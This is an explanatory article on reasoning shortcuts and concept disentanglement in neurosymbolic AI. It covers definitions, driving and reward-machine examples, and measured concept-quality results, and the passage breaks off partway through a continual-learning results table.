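# Concept disentanglement in neurosymbolic AI and the costs of entangled concepts

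## Concepts, rules and what it means for concepts to be separated

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. In a common design, a neural network turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into a short list of named properties ("there is a red light", "the left digit is 4"), and a reasoning step then derives the answer from those properties. This design is attractive because a person can write the rules down, check that answers comply with them, and see which properties led to a given answer. All of this presumes that the names are accurate, so that a unit called "red light" responds to red lights and nothing else.

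### From an image to an answer

A *neurosymbolic predictor* has two parts: a neural network, called the *concept extractor*, and an *inference layer* that applies rules a person wrote in advance. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems and their failures, gives a driving example. The concept extractor maps a dashcam image to probabilities for three *concepts*: 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". The inference layer receives only these probabilities, not the image, and applies the rule that the car must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the concepts are independent given the image, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the output, called the *label*, is "stop" with probability 0.92. A concept bottleneck model is closely related, with the same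 first stage, but it learns the second from data.

Training data for neurosymbolic predictors usually pair each input with only the correct label. Concept labels cost extra, and few data sets for reasoning tasks have anything like those in BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes that labels each image for 21 concepts as well as four possible actions. Many researchers also thought concept labels were unnecessary. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, described a general consensus that the rules ensure that learned concepts have their intended meanings. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues link this kind of confidence to logic programming, where a symbol means whatever the programmer declares. In a neural network, a concept's name is only a tag on an output unit. Training adjusts the unit until the answers are correct, but the concept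 itself remains a latent variable, meaning that the data don't record its value.

### DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks

Most experiments on concept quality use one of three systems, which differ in how they make rules compatible with gradient-based training.

DeepProbLog is a programming language that puts probabilistic logic on top of a neural network. It computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all concept vectors that entail it:

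p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x)

Here x is the input, y the label, c a vector of concept values and K the rules. If the task is to add two handwritten digits, the probability of the answer 9 is the sum of the probabilities of the ten digit pairs from (0, 9) to (9, 0). A label that contradicts the rules gets probability zero. The number of concept vectors grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a compact circuit that computes the sum. Training raises the average log-probability of the correct labels.

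The Semantic Loss turns the same sum, the probability that the network gives to concept vectors consistent with the correct label, into a penalty by taking its negative logarithm. For the dashcam image above, the penalty is about 0.08 if the correct label is "stop" and about 2.5 if it is "go". Training adds a weighted version of this penalty to an ordinary classification loss. After training, the network predicts the label directly without using the rules, so its predictions can violate them.

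Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. Usually "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which again gives 0.92 for the dashcam image. This formula doesn't always agree with probability. For example, it gives "red light or red light" a score of 0.99, although the statement means the same as "red light", which scores 0.9. At test time the system takes the most likely concept vector and picks the label that best satisfies the rules.

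These differences disappear when the extractor puts all its probability on one concept vector, because all three systems then favour the label that ordinary logic would give. Marconato and colleagues used this in 2023 to prove that, when the concepts determine a unique label, the three systems share every optimal solution in which the extractor is certain of its concepts. This includes solutions with the wrong concepts, so switching between the systems does not remove them.

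### Right answers from wrong concepts

Wrong solutions of this kind are easy to construct. Suppose the training set has only two sums of handwritten digits, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the network reads each digit on its own. Reading every digit correctly fits both examples, but so does reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. More data can help. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then does the same for 3 and 2. But more scenes won't correct a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights, because it still stops whenever it should.

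Researchers call such a solution a *reasoning shortcut*. The formal definition separates the *true concepts* G, which are the properties actually present in the input, from the *learned concepts* C, which are the values that the model predicts under the same names. Write L(θ) for the average log-probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the correct training labels. By the definition that Marconato and colleagues gave in 2023, the concept distribution p_θ(C | X) is a reasoning shortcut if

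L(θ) = max L(θ′) over all θ′, and p_θ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X),

where p* is the true distribution. The condition on L does a lot of work. It excludes models with poor concepts that are merely undertrained, because better optimisation would repair those. A shortcut already has the best score that training can award.

The definition has since changed slightly, although *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) keeps the 2023 wording. In the survey, Marconato and colleagues define a shortcut as any non-identity map from true concept vectors to learned ones that the extractor can learn and that preserves the correct label for every combination of true concepts in the training data. Under this definition, a model can identify every concept correctly in training and still have a shortcut if its map is wrong for combinations it never saw. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts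 in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a task is free of them if exactly one assignment of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

### Separated concepts, and four ways to get them wrong

None of these definitions mentions separation. *Disentanglement* is a different property, and Marconato and colleagues define it by a factorisation. A model with k concepts is disentangled if and only if

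p(C | G) = p(C₁ | G₁) · p(C₂ | G₂) · … · p(C_k | G_k).

The factorisation means that each learned concept depends only on its own true concept. This differs from independence of the concepts given the image, which many systems assume for speed. A network that sees the whole image can satisfy that assumption and still let pedestrians influence its prediction of "red light". *Entanglement* is the failure of the factorisation, and the word also covers learned concepts that respond to irrelevant features of the input. A related problem in concept bottleneck models is *leakage*, in which a concept carries information beyond its own meaning.

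Factorisation is a strong restriction, since with two binary concepts only 16 of the 4⁴ = 256 ways to map the four true pairs to learned pairs factorise. The table is a compressed confusion table for five of the 256. Each cell gives the learned pair (C₁, C₂) that the model outputs for the true pair on the left. C₂ is always correct except under swapping.

| True pair (G₁, G₂) | Correct | Mixing | Inversion | Swapping | Collapse |
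|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| What C₁ computes | G₁ | G₁ or G₂ | not G₁ | G₂ | always 1 |
| Factorises? | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

*Mixing* means that one learned concept responds to several true ones; here C₁ is 1 when either property is present. Mixing and swapping both break the factorisation because they make C₁ depend on G₂. Inversion preserves it because C₁, though always wrong, depends only on G₁. *Collapse* means that several true values are mapped to the same learned value. The version in the table factorises, since a constant depends on nothing. Some other collapses do not, such as when a model outputs (0, 0) if the two true bits agree and (0, 1) if they differ.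 The categories also overlap. For example, the mixing map is also a collapse because it sends both (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 1).

*Flipping* is a convenient word for inversion, swapping, and the exchange of two values of one concept, as when a network reads every 4 as an 8 and every 8 as a 4. Exchanging values within one concept keeps the factorisation.

The rule determines whether any of these maps is a reasoning shortcut. If the label is "C₁ or C₂", mixing and swapping give the right answer on all four pairs, but inverting C₁ does not. If the label is the parity of the two bits, swapping them or inverting both gives the right answer on all four pairs, but mixing does not. If the rule does not use C₁, its predicted value has no effect on the answer. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a network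 misjudged the size of an object in a rendered scene but the answer was still right because the program happened not to use that object.

These words have no fixed usage, and other papers use them in different senses. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) use "mix" when they are measuring concept collapse. In the survey, Marconato and colleagues say that a shortcut "flips" bits when it inverts all of them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* uses the term "concept swaps", and *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* uses "symbol hallucination" for symbols that do not appear in the input but lead to the correct output.

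"Disentanglement" is used even more loosely. In representation learning it usually means one latent variable per underlying factor, regardless of order or scale. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) uses a definition in this tradition, requiring each learned concept to equal a single true concept up to an invertible transformation. The results differ from those of the factorisation. Swapping now counts as disentangled, because C₁ is a perfect copy of G₂ under the wrong name, but collapse to a constant does not, because G₁ can't be recovered from a constant. When this definition holds, a standard matching algorithm can work out which learned concept corresponds to which true one, and someone can then correct the names.

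"Disentanglement" can also describe how the extractor is built. In their list of remedies, Marconato and colleagues use it for an extractor that processes independent objects in the input separately. This guarantees the factorisation for two digits with one concept each, but not for a red triangle, because colour and shape belong to the same object and the network can still confuse them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) accordingly tests both "input disentanglement", which processes each concept in isolation from the rest of the input, and "predicate disentanglement", which gives each set of mutually exclusive classes, such as the colours or the shapes, its own branch of the network.

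### Measuring concept quality

With concept labels for a test set, anyone can check the learned concepts directly. The most common figure is *concept F1*. For each concept value, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the model's detections are correct) and recall (how many true occurrences it detects), and the reported score averages over values or concepts. A *confusion matrix* gives more detail, with true concepts in the rows and learned ones in the columns. Bortolotti and colleagues add a *collapse score*,

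Cls = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of different concept vectors that occur in the test set, as truth or as prediction, and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. Zero means that the model uses them all. A score near 1 means that it gets by on a few.

Applied to the five maps above, with the four true pairs equally common, the measures come out as follows.

| | C₁ = 1 when G₁ = 0 | C₁ = 1 when G₁ = 1 | Accuracy of C₁ | Collapse score |
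|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Mixing | 50% | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Inversion | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Swapping | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Collapse | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

No single column detects every failure. The collapse score misses inversion and swapping, a limitation that Marconato and colleagues note for a model that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. Under swapping, the accuracy of C₁ is no better than chance, even though C₁ detects G₂ perfectly. Only a matrix that compares every learned concept with every true one would show this.

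Trained models show the same divergence. On Kand-Logic, a task about whether images of coloured shapes share a pattern, Bortolotti and colleagues measured a label F1 of 0.87 for DeepProbLog, with a concept F1 of 0.25 and a collapse score of 0.69. Logic Tensor Networks reached 0.77 on labels and 0.35 on concepts, with a collapse score of 0.00. Both models learned poor concepts, but only DeepProbLog's collapsed. On the parity of four handwritten bits, DeepProbLog had a label accuracy of 0.99, a concept accuracy of 0.51 and almost no collapse. The spread between runs was small (0.06) and each bit had its own network, so a typical run most likely inverted two of the four bits, which leaves parity unchanged.

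Label accuracy cannot reveal any of this. A shortcut by definition matches the correct solution's accuracy on the training labels, and it also does so on any test set that contains the same combinations of concepts under the same rule. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) calls shortcuts "invisible at the label level". The direct measures of concept quality all need concept labels, which most training sets lack.

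### The claim at issue

Marconato and colleagues stress that a predictor with a shortcut can be as accurate, and as compliant with the rules, as one with correct concepts. The shortcut causes problems when someone reuses the concepts under new rules, reads them as an explanation, or uses them to prove a property such as "this car always stops for pedestrians", because all of these rely on the concepts' names being correct. The claim is that a neurosymbolic predictor can be trusted for these purposes only if each learned concept tracks one real property and nothing else. The factorisation captures only the requirement that a concept track nothing else, since a model can factorise perfectly and still have every value of C₁ backwards. So the claim needs evidence on how much damage entangled concepts do, how much protection separation gives by itself, whether separation helps with new combinations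 of familiar properties, and whether training can produce it without concept labels.

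## A driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues used the example of a car that must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. Either one is enough, so the right action doesn't depend on which is present. They showed how the car could choose the right action in every training scene even though its concepts mean the wrong thing.

### Four scenes and 27 ways to get them right

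There are only four kinds of scene. Each pair in the table gives the model's output for "red light", then its output for "pedestrian".

| Scene | Correct action | Correct concepts | "Red light" fires for either cause | Pedestrians read as red lights | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Pedestrian only | stop | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
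| Red light only | stop | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Both | stop | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

All four models choose the right action in every scene, stopping in the same three. The model that labels pedestrians as red lights never activates the concept "pedestrian".

A model must output (0, 0) for the empty road to follow the rule, but in each of the other three scenes, any of the three pairs containing a 1 gives the right action. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible models, of which 26 are reasoning shortcuts.

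Better data won't help, because the four rows already cover every combination of the two causes and none of the actions is mislabelled. Each of the 27 models gives every correct action a probability of 1, and more frames would only repeat the same four rows. The symmetry also holds for probabilities between 0 and 1. If the network swaps its probabilities of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the probability of "stop" is still 0.92.

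Separation, which lets each learned concept depend only on its own true concept, leaves only the correct model in this example. Both concepts must be off for the empty road, so each stays off whenever its cause is absent. In the scene with only a pedestrian, "red light" is therefore off, so "pedestrian" must be on. The same reasoning applies to "red light". But this depends on the training data including scenes with a single cause. If every pedestrian in the data crossed at a red light, a separated model whose "pedestrian" concept never turned on would also fit the data.

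### The ordinary car and the ambulance

If the car will only ever apply this one rule, all 26 shortcuts seem harmless. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that shortcuts "are not an issue" where the only goal is accurate predictions that comply with the rules. That seems right, as long as the rule and the mix of scenes stay the same.

Problems arise when someone reuses the concepts. For example, an ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people, so its emergency rule is to stop exactly when there is a pedestrian. If its builders keep the car's concept extractor and change only the rule, the four models act as follows.

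| Scene in an emergency | Correct action | "Red light" fires for either cause | Pedestrians read as red lights | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | **go** | **go** |
| Red light only | go | go | go | **stop** |
| Both | stop | stop | **go** | stop |

The model that reads pedestrians as red lights drives on whenever someone is in the road. The model with swapped names drives on when there is a pedestrian and no red light, and it also waits at red lights that it could pass. The model whose "red light" concept fires for either a pedestrian or a red light has entangled concepts but makes no mistakes, because the new rule uses only "pedestrian", which is correct. So the damage depends on whether the new rule uses the concept that is wrong.

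Complying with the rules does not make the model safe. Systems such as DeepProbLog guarantee that the action follows from the *learned* concepts. If the extractor mistakes a pedestrian for a red light and outputs "red light, no pedestrian", the emergency rule gives "go", and the ambulance drives at the pedestrian while complying with its rules. The objection asks for both accuracy and compliance, but once the rule changes, the model still complies and is no longer accurate.

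Adding a rule can also corrupt a second concept. Marconato and colleagues describe fine-tuning the same driving model on a new rule about stop signs. Because stop signs also require the car to stop, the extractor may learn to treat them as red lights. To measure losses of this kind, Bortolotti and colleagues included the ambulance scenario in SDD-OIA, a computer-rendered counterpart of the BDD-OIA driving dataset.

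### Explanations and proofs that use the wrong concept

Some uses of the concepts go wrong even if the rule never changes. One is explanation. A neurosymbolic predictor can justify an action by listing the concepts that triggered the rule. With swapped names, the car stops for a pedestrian and gives "red light" as the reason. The action is right, but an engineer who reads the explanation will look for a traffic light that isn't there. The argument for separation runs like this:

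1. An explanation is true only if the property it names is present in the scene.
2. A concept that also responds to other properties can fire when its own property is absent.
3. The car's actions don't show when this happens, because the rule gives the same answer for either cause.
4. So people can rely on the explanations only if each concept responds to its own property and nothing else.

The second premise is true of the confusions in the table, but not of every kind of entanglement. Suppose the "red light" concept is always correct except that it switches off when a pedestrian is present. It is entangled because it depends on pedestrians, but it never fires without a red light, so explanations that use it can omit a real cause but never include a false one. The conclusion also gives a condition that is necessary but not sufficient, because an inverted concept would meet it.

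The other use is formal verification, which aims to prove that a model has some property on all inputs of a given kind, where testing covers only a sample. An engineer writes the property as a logical formula, translates the network into logic as well, and uses an automated reasoning tool to check whether the two are compatible. A property such as "the car always stops for a pedestrian" needs a definition of "pedestrian", which nobody can write in terms of pixels. The engineer therefore takes the definition from a trained concept extractor, which may come from a third party. The argument is similar:

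1. The tool proves that the car stops whenever the learned concept "pedestrian" fires.
2. The engineer wants to know that the car stops whenever a pedestrian is present.
3. The proof settles this only if the learned concept fires for every pedestrian.
4. So a proof stated in a corrupted concept can be valid and still fail to establish that pedestrians are safe.

The problem is especially serious for the ambulance, whose emergency rule is to stop exactly when "pedestrian" fires. The tool can immediately prove the property "the ambulance stops for pedestrians", whatever the extractor has learned. If the extractor has swapped the names "pedestrian" and "red light", the proof actually establishes that the ambulance stops at red lights. If it reads pedestrians as red lights, "pedestrian" never fires, and the property holds only because no case can violate it.

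However, verifying this property does not require separated concepts. A "pedestrian" concept that fires for every pedestrian and also for every red light is badly entangled, but the proof still holds for real pedestrians. The ambulance would just stop more often than it needs to. The two arguments do show that a concept has to be correct in the respects that a particular use relies on. If people want to reuse an extractor under any rule, explanation or proof, every concept has to be fully correct, and therefore separated.

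### One more rule

Editing the rules can sometimes break the symmetry without any concept labels. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that red and green lights exclude each other. If a pedestrian steps in front of a car that has a green light, a model that always reads pedestrians as red lights would output "red light" and "green light" together, which the new rule forbids. The model must still stop, and "pedestrian" is the only reason for stopping that the rules still allow. They note that this works only if the training data contain pedestrians and green lights together.

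The new rule is not enough to guarantee correct concepts if the network is flexible. Three concepts give six kinds of scene if the light is never both red and green. Without the new rule, 5,184 mappings from true to learned concepts give the right action in all six. The rule cuts this to 1,024, only one of which is correct. Many of the others satisfy the rule by getting the green light wrong. Because the stopping rule doesn't use "green light", a flexible network can mark the green light as absent whenever a pedestrian appears and still classify the pedestrian as a red light. It can also identify pedestrians correctly at green lights but confuse them with red lights everywhere else.

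So the extra rule eliminates a model that makes the same confusion in every scene, but not one whose confusion depends on what else is in view. Excluding the second kind of model requires another restriction on the network, such as concept labels or an architecture that keeps the concepts separate. The survey therefore lists knowledge editing as a strategy that is not guaranteed to reduce shortcuts in general, and that nobody had evaluated on the benchmarks it covers.

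### The 2023 experiment on dashcam frames

The BDD-OIA data set can be used to look for such confusions in real traffic. It has about 16,000 frames from driving videos for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,500 for testing. Its four actions are moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right, and its 21 binary concepts describe the reasons for them. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives the rules for turning. A left turn needs at least one of three enabling concepts (a left lane, a green light for the turn, or traffic to follow) and none of three blocking ones (no left lane, an obstacle, or a solid line).

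Marconato and colleagues counted the mappings that would give the right actions even if the data contained every combination of concepts that these rules allow. There are 7⁷ · 280²⁸⁰ · (7⁷ · 57⁵⁷)², or roughly 10⁹⁰³. The largest factor, 280²⁸⁰, comes from the 280 concept vectors that all mean "stop".

They used an object-detection network to turn each frame into 2,048 numbers. A second network predicted all 21 concepts together from those numbers, so nothing in the design forced the concepts to be separate. They chose DeepProbLog for the reasoning because it was the only one of the three systems they studied that guarantees compliance with the rules. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs of the test-set F1 scores, averaged over the four actions or the 21 concepts.

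| Model | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy penalty | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| DeepProbLog with concept supervision | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.1 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only, then frozen | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |
| Concept bottleneck model with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.1 |

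Ten runs of plain DeepProbLog had almost the same action score, but their concept scores varied widely, as the standard deviations in the first row show. Driving performance would have been almost no help in choosing between those runs.

Concept supervision raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3. Even with every concept labeled in every training frame, no model's concept score got much above 60, so it is fairer to compare plain DeepProbLog's 39.4 with 60 than with 100. The entropy penalty, which needs no concept labels, pushes the network to use both values of each concept equally often across the data. It raised the concept score by about 9 points and slightly improved the action score. But the penalty contains no information about what a concept means, and an even split is the wrong target for concepts that are rarely present.

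The concept bottleneck model scored within a point of plain DeepProbLog on actions and had the best concept score, so good concepts and good actions are compatible on this data. But it uses a learned layer instead of fixed rules, so it can't guarantee compliance, and its extra concepts have no names that a person could check.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole concept gap, since some of the concept errors may be ordinary mistakes. By the 2023 definition, a shortcut achieves the best possible training score, and we can't conclude from a test score of 71.4 that any of these models did.

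The confusion matrices give more direct evidence. Marconato and colleagues drew one for each action from the training frames, using whole concept vectors. For some actions, plain DeepProbLog put every row into a single column, which means it described all the scenes in the same way. This concept collapse resembles what the same researchers found in entangled models on a small artificial task. With concept supervision, the entries moved much closer to the diagonal of correct predictions for every action except turning left.

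The exception was due to the annotations. In many frames where the car could turn left, the annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent. The paper reports only 154, 885 and 365 positive labels for the three enabling concepts, compared with 7,805 for "green light". The labels on such frames conflict, because the action label requires at least one enabling concept to be on, while the concept labels require all three to be off. Every version of DeepProbLog ended up predicting these concepts as absent. Concept supervision could not correct the error, because it trains the network to reproduce the annotations.

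### Later results on the same task

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a comparison of three systems on BDD-OIA over ten random seeds. DeepProbLog had the best action score, 63.7, and the worst concept score, 10.4. BEARS, an ensemble designed to show when concepts are being confused, scored 60.8 and 19.3, and the paper's own diffusion model scored 61.7 and 18.5. DeepProbLog's concept score is 29 points lower than in the 2023 experiment, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing systems within the same experiment. DeepProbLog's confidence in its concepts also differed from its accuracy by 39 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for BEARS and 19 for the diffusion model.

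*Right for the Right Reasons* reports that *prototypes* produce significantly better concepts on BDD-OIA. The method averages the internal representations of a handful of labelled examples of each concept, then classifies new inputs by their distance to these averages. This ties a concept's name to real examples with much less work than labelling every frame.

Large pretrained models don't solve the problem either. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on SDD-OIA. One such model had a concept accuracy of 0% before fine-tuning on concept labels and 37.33% afterwards. A score of exactly zero suggests that the measure counts an image only if all 21 concepts are right, which is a much stricter test than an average F1. In the paper's tests, corrupting concepts at random lowered the accuracy of both the concepts and the answers,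 unlike shortcuts, which leave the answers correct.

No known method has prevented every shortcut on BDD-OIA. In the August 2026 version of their survey, Marconato and colleagues list ten strategies against shortcuts. Researchers had tried four of them on this data: concept supervision, prototypes, entropy maximisation, and a form of weak supervision that infers plausible concepts from the answer. The other six were untested there, including architectural disentanglement, the strategy most relevant to the claim about separation. Applying it to a street scene requires first dividing the frame into objects, usually with an object detector, which makes mistakes too.

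## What wrong concepts cost when they are reused

Reuse is one of the main attractions of neurosymbolic predictors. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues list several uses for a trained concept extractor beyond its original task, including continual learning, formal verification and *shielding*, which blocks an agent's unsafe actions. The example of the ambulance that reuses a car's confused concepts shows how reuse can fail in principle. Researchers have measured how much performance trained systems lose on new tasks, new combinations of objects or new rules.

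The size of the loss depends partly on whether renaming can repair the concepts. If a network labels every 4 as "8" and every 8 as "4", swapping the two names gives later tasks the correct digits. If it labels both as "8", renaming can't help, because the output is the same for either digit. Renaming works only if different true values always give different learned values.

Mixing often loses information in the same way. For example, a "red light" concept that fires for either a red light or a pedestrian has the same value for a pedestrian alone as for a pedestrian at a red light. But some mixed concepts lose no information. If C₁ is 1 exactly when two binary properties differ, and C₂ copies the second property, then C₁ depends on both properties, but both can be recovered from C₁ and C₂ together.

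### The gem and the pickaxe

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Some rewards depend on what the agent did earlier, which an image of the current scene doesn't show. A *reward machine* tracks the relevant history. It has a small set of states, such as "has the gem", and moves between them when it receives symbols, such as "gem" or "door". Its current state determines the reward.

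Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, let a neural network supply the symbols, so that the machine can work from raw images. If p_t(i) is the network's probability for symbol i at step t, M_i is the table of state changes that symbol i causes, and q_t is the vector of probabilities for the machine's states, then

q_t = Σ_i p_t(i) · q_{t−1} M_i.

The predicted reward follows from q_t. Training adjusts the network until the predicted rewards match the real ones, without anyone labelling a gem or a door.

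Their test world is a grid inspired by the video game Minecraft, with a gem, a pickaxe, a door, a lava cell and empty cells. Suppose the agent must collect the gem and the pickaxe in either order and then reach the door. If the network swaps the names "gem" and "pickaxe", the agent performs just as well on this task. When it picks up the gem, the machine moves to the state "has the pickaxe". That state is as close to the end of the task as the correct one, so the reward is the same. The agent still learns which item to fetch next, because the wrong state always occurs in the same situation.

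The next task might be to bring the gem to the door and leave the pickaxe alone. Umili and colleagues point out that a machine with a trained network can compute rewards even where the environment supplies none. With the names swapped, the machine would reward the agent for bringing the pickaxe. If the environment does supply rewards for the new task, further training can correct the network, but the agent needs more experience. One labelled image of each item would reveal the swap, and exchanging the two names would fix it.

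Lava is a harder problem because the original task doesn't mention it, so the network can label lava as empty without losing reward. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to map the five symbols to one another, and eight of them give the right reward on every possible route. In these eight, the door is correct, the gem and the pickaxe are either correct or swapped, and lava and empty cells can each be labeled "lava" or "empty". Four of the eight give lava and empty cells the same symbol, so renaming symbols can't help an agent with one of those mappings if its next task is to avoid lava.

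Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds all such mappings for a given task. Tasks that required visiting items, sometimes in a fixed order, had an average of 27.3 mappings, including the correct one, and tasks that also required avoiding something had 6. In training, their agents earned almost as much reward as agents that received the true symbols, but an agent can earn high rewards even with swapped names. Each agent trained on a single task, so the experiments don't measure how much a swap would hurt performance on the next task.

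Separating the concepts would not prevent these errors. Exactly one symbol applies at each step, so the network predicts a single concept with five possible values. The factorisation that defines disentanglement always holds for a single concept, so both the swap and the lava error involve wrong meanings but no entanglement. If the designer instead encoded "gem" and "pickaxe" as two yes-or-no concepts, the same swap would break the factorisation.

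### Ten thousand tasks at once

Training on many tasks can eliminate a swap, because exchanging the names of the gem and the pickaxe changes the rewards in tasks that treat them differently. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained one symbol network and one agent on 10,000 tasks. The tasks were written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "reach the egg, then the pickaxe, then the door, and never touch lava before that". The agent received 1 for success, −1 for an irreversible failure, and 0 otherwise.

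They then tested the agent without further training, including on tasks with longer sequences or more sequences than it had seen. The table gives the agent's average total reward with the learned symbols, then that of an agent given the true symbols.

| Tasks | Like the training tasks | Longer sequences | More sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, parallel sequences | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
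| Grid world, with something to avoid | 0.990 / 0.992 | 0.767 / 0.745 | 0.962 / 0.964 |
| Continuous plane, parallel sequences | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.930 / 0.983 |

In the grid world, using learned symbols caused essentially no drop in performance. An older method by Kuo and colleagues, which never predicts named symbols, scored only 0.430 on the longer parallel sequences there.

The largest gap, about 0.05, appeared on the continuous plane, where the symbols stand for coloured zones. The network was more than 95% accurate, and Pannacci and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to the difficulty of judging whether the agent is close enough to a zone to count as inside it. These are ordinary perceptual errors, not a shortcut. When tasks on the plane included a zone to avoid, the agents failed even with the true symbols, although the network still learned to recognise the zones.

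### When the tasks come one after another

In *continual learning*, a model trains on one task after another and can store only a few old examples, so it doesn't have all these constraints at the same time. Neural networks tend to lose old skills under these conditions, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) used DeepProbLog to study sequences of tasks that share concepts.

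One sequence has two tasks about adding handwritten digits. The first contains only even digits, in four sums: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. The second contains every sum of two odd digits. The four even sums don't determine the value of each digit. If the network reads 4 as a, it must read 6 as 10 − a, 0 as a − 4, 8 as 12 − a and 2 as a − 2 to get the sums right. Any whole number a from 4 to 9 works, but only a = 4 is correct, so there are five shortcuts.

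DeepProbLog often learned a = 9, because a handwritten 4 can look like a 9. It then read 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. After the first task, renaming could still repair this, since the five even digits had five different names. But the sums in the second task force the network to read every odd digit correctly, so each even digit now shares a name with an odd one. For example, 4 and 9 are both read as "9". Renaming can no longer repair the error, because ten digits have collapsed into five names. The model can still answer every training example from both tasks correctly.

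The shortcut reads 0, 2 and 4 as five higher than they are, and 6 and 8 as five lower. These errors cancel in the four training sums, but they make every sum of an even and an odd digit wrong by five. For example, the model computes 4 + 1 as 10.

A longer sequence of five tasks uses rendered images of two objects. The model must decide whether the objects have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Each task has two new colours and two new shapes, so the model never has to distinguish a colour in one task from a colour in another. It can learn one value for grey and another for red in the first task, then reuse those values for green and blue in the second.

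In this sequence, the test on new combinations distinguishes collapse from renaming. A model that gave all ten colours the wrong names but kept them distinct would still classify two objects correctly as matching or not. A wrong answer can therefore come only from merging distinct colours or shapes, or from an ordinary error in perception. The correct answer for every test image with a new combination is "neither". A model that sorted the colours evenly into two values, and did the same with the shapes, would give that answer about a quarter of the time.

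### Remembering concepts as well as answers

A standard defence against forgetting is to store some old examples and keep training on them. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the old model's outputs for the answers and trains the new model to reproduce them. Marconato and colleagues proposed a method called COOL, which stores the old model's *concept* predictions. For each stored input x with correct answer y, it adds the penalty

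α · KL(p_θ(C | x) ‖ q(x)) − β · log p_θ(y | x; K),

where q(x) is the stored concept distribution, KL measures how far the new distribution has moved from it, K stands for the rules, and α and β are weights. COOL also trains on concept labels for a small share of the examples. The researchers proved a bound that motivates the method: a model that does well on the new task will also do well on the old ones if its predecessor did and its concept predictions for the old inputs have changed little.

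The table gives percentages measured after the last task. "Answers" and "concepts" are averages over the tests for all tasks in the sequence, and "new" is answer accuracy on new combinations.

| Method and share of concept labels | Digits: answers | Digits: concepts | Digits: new | Objects: answers | Objects: concepts | Objects: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER, 0% | 41.4 | 19.6 | 7.9 | 77.7 | 7.7 | 27.5 |
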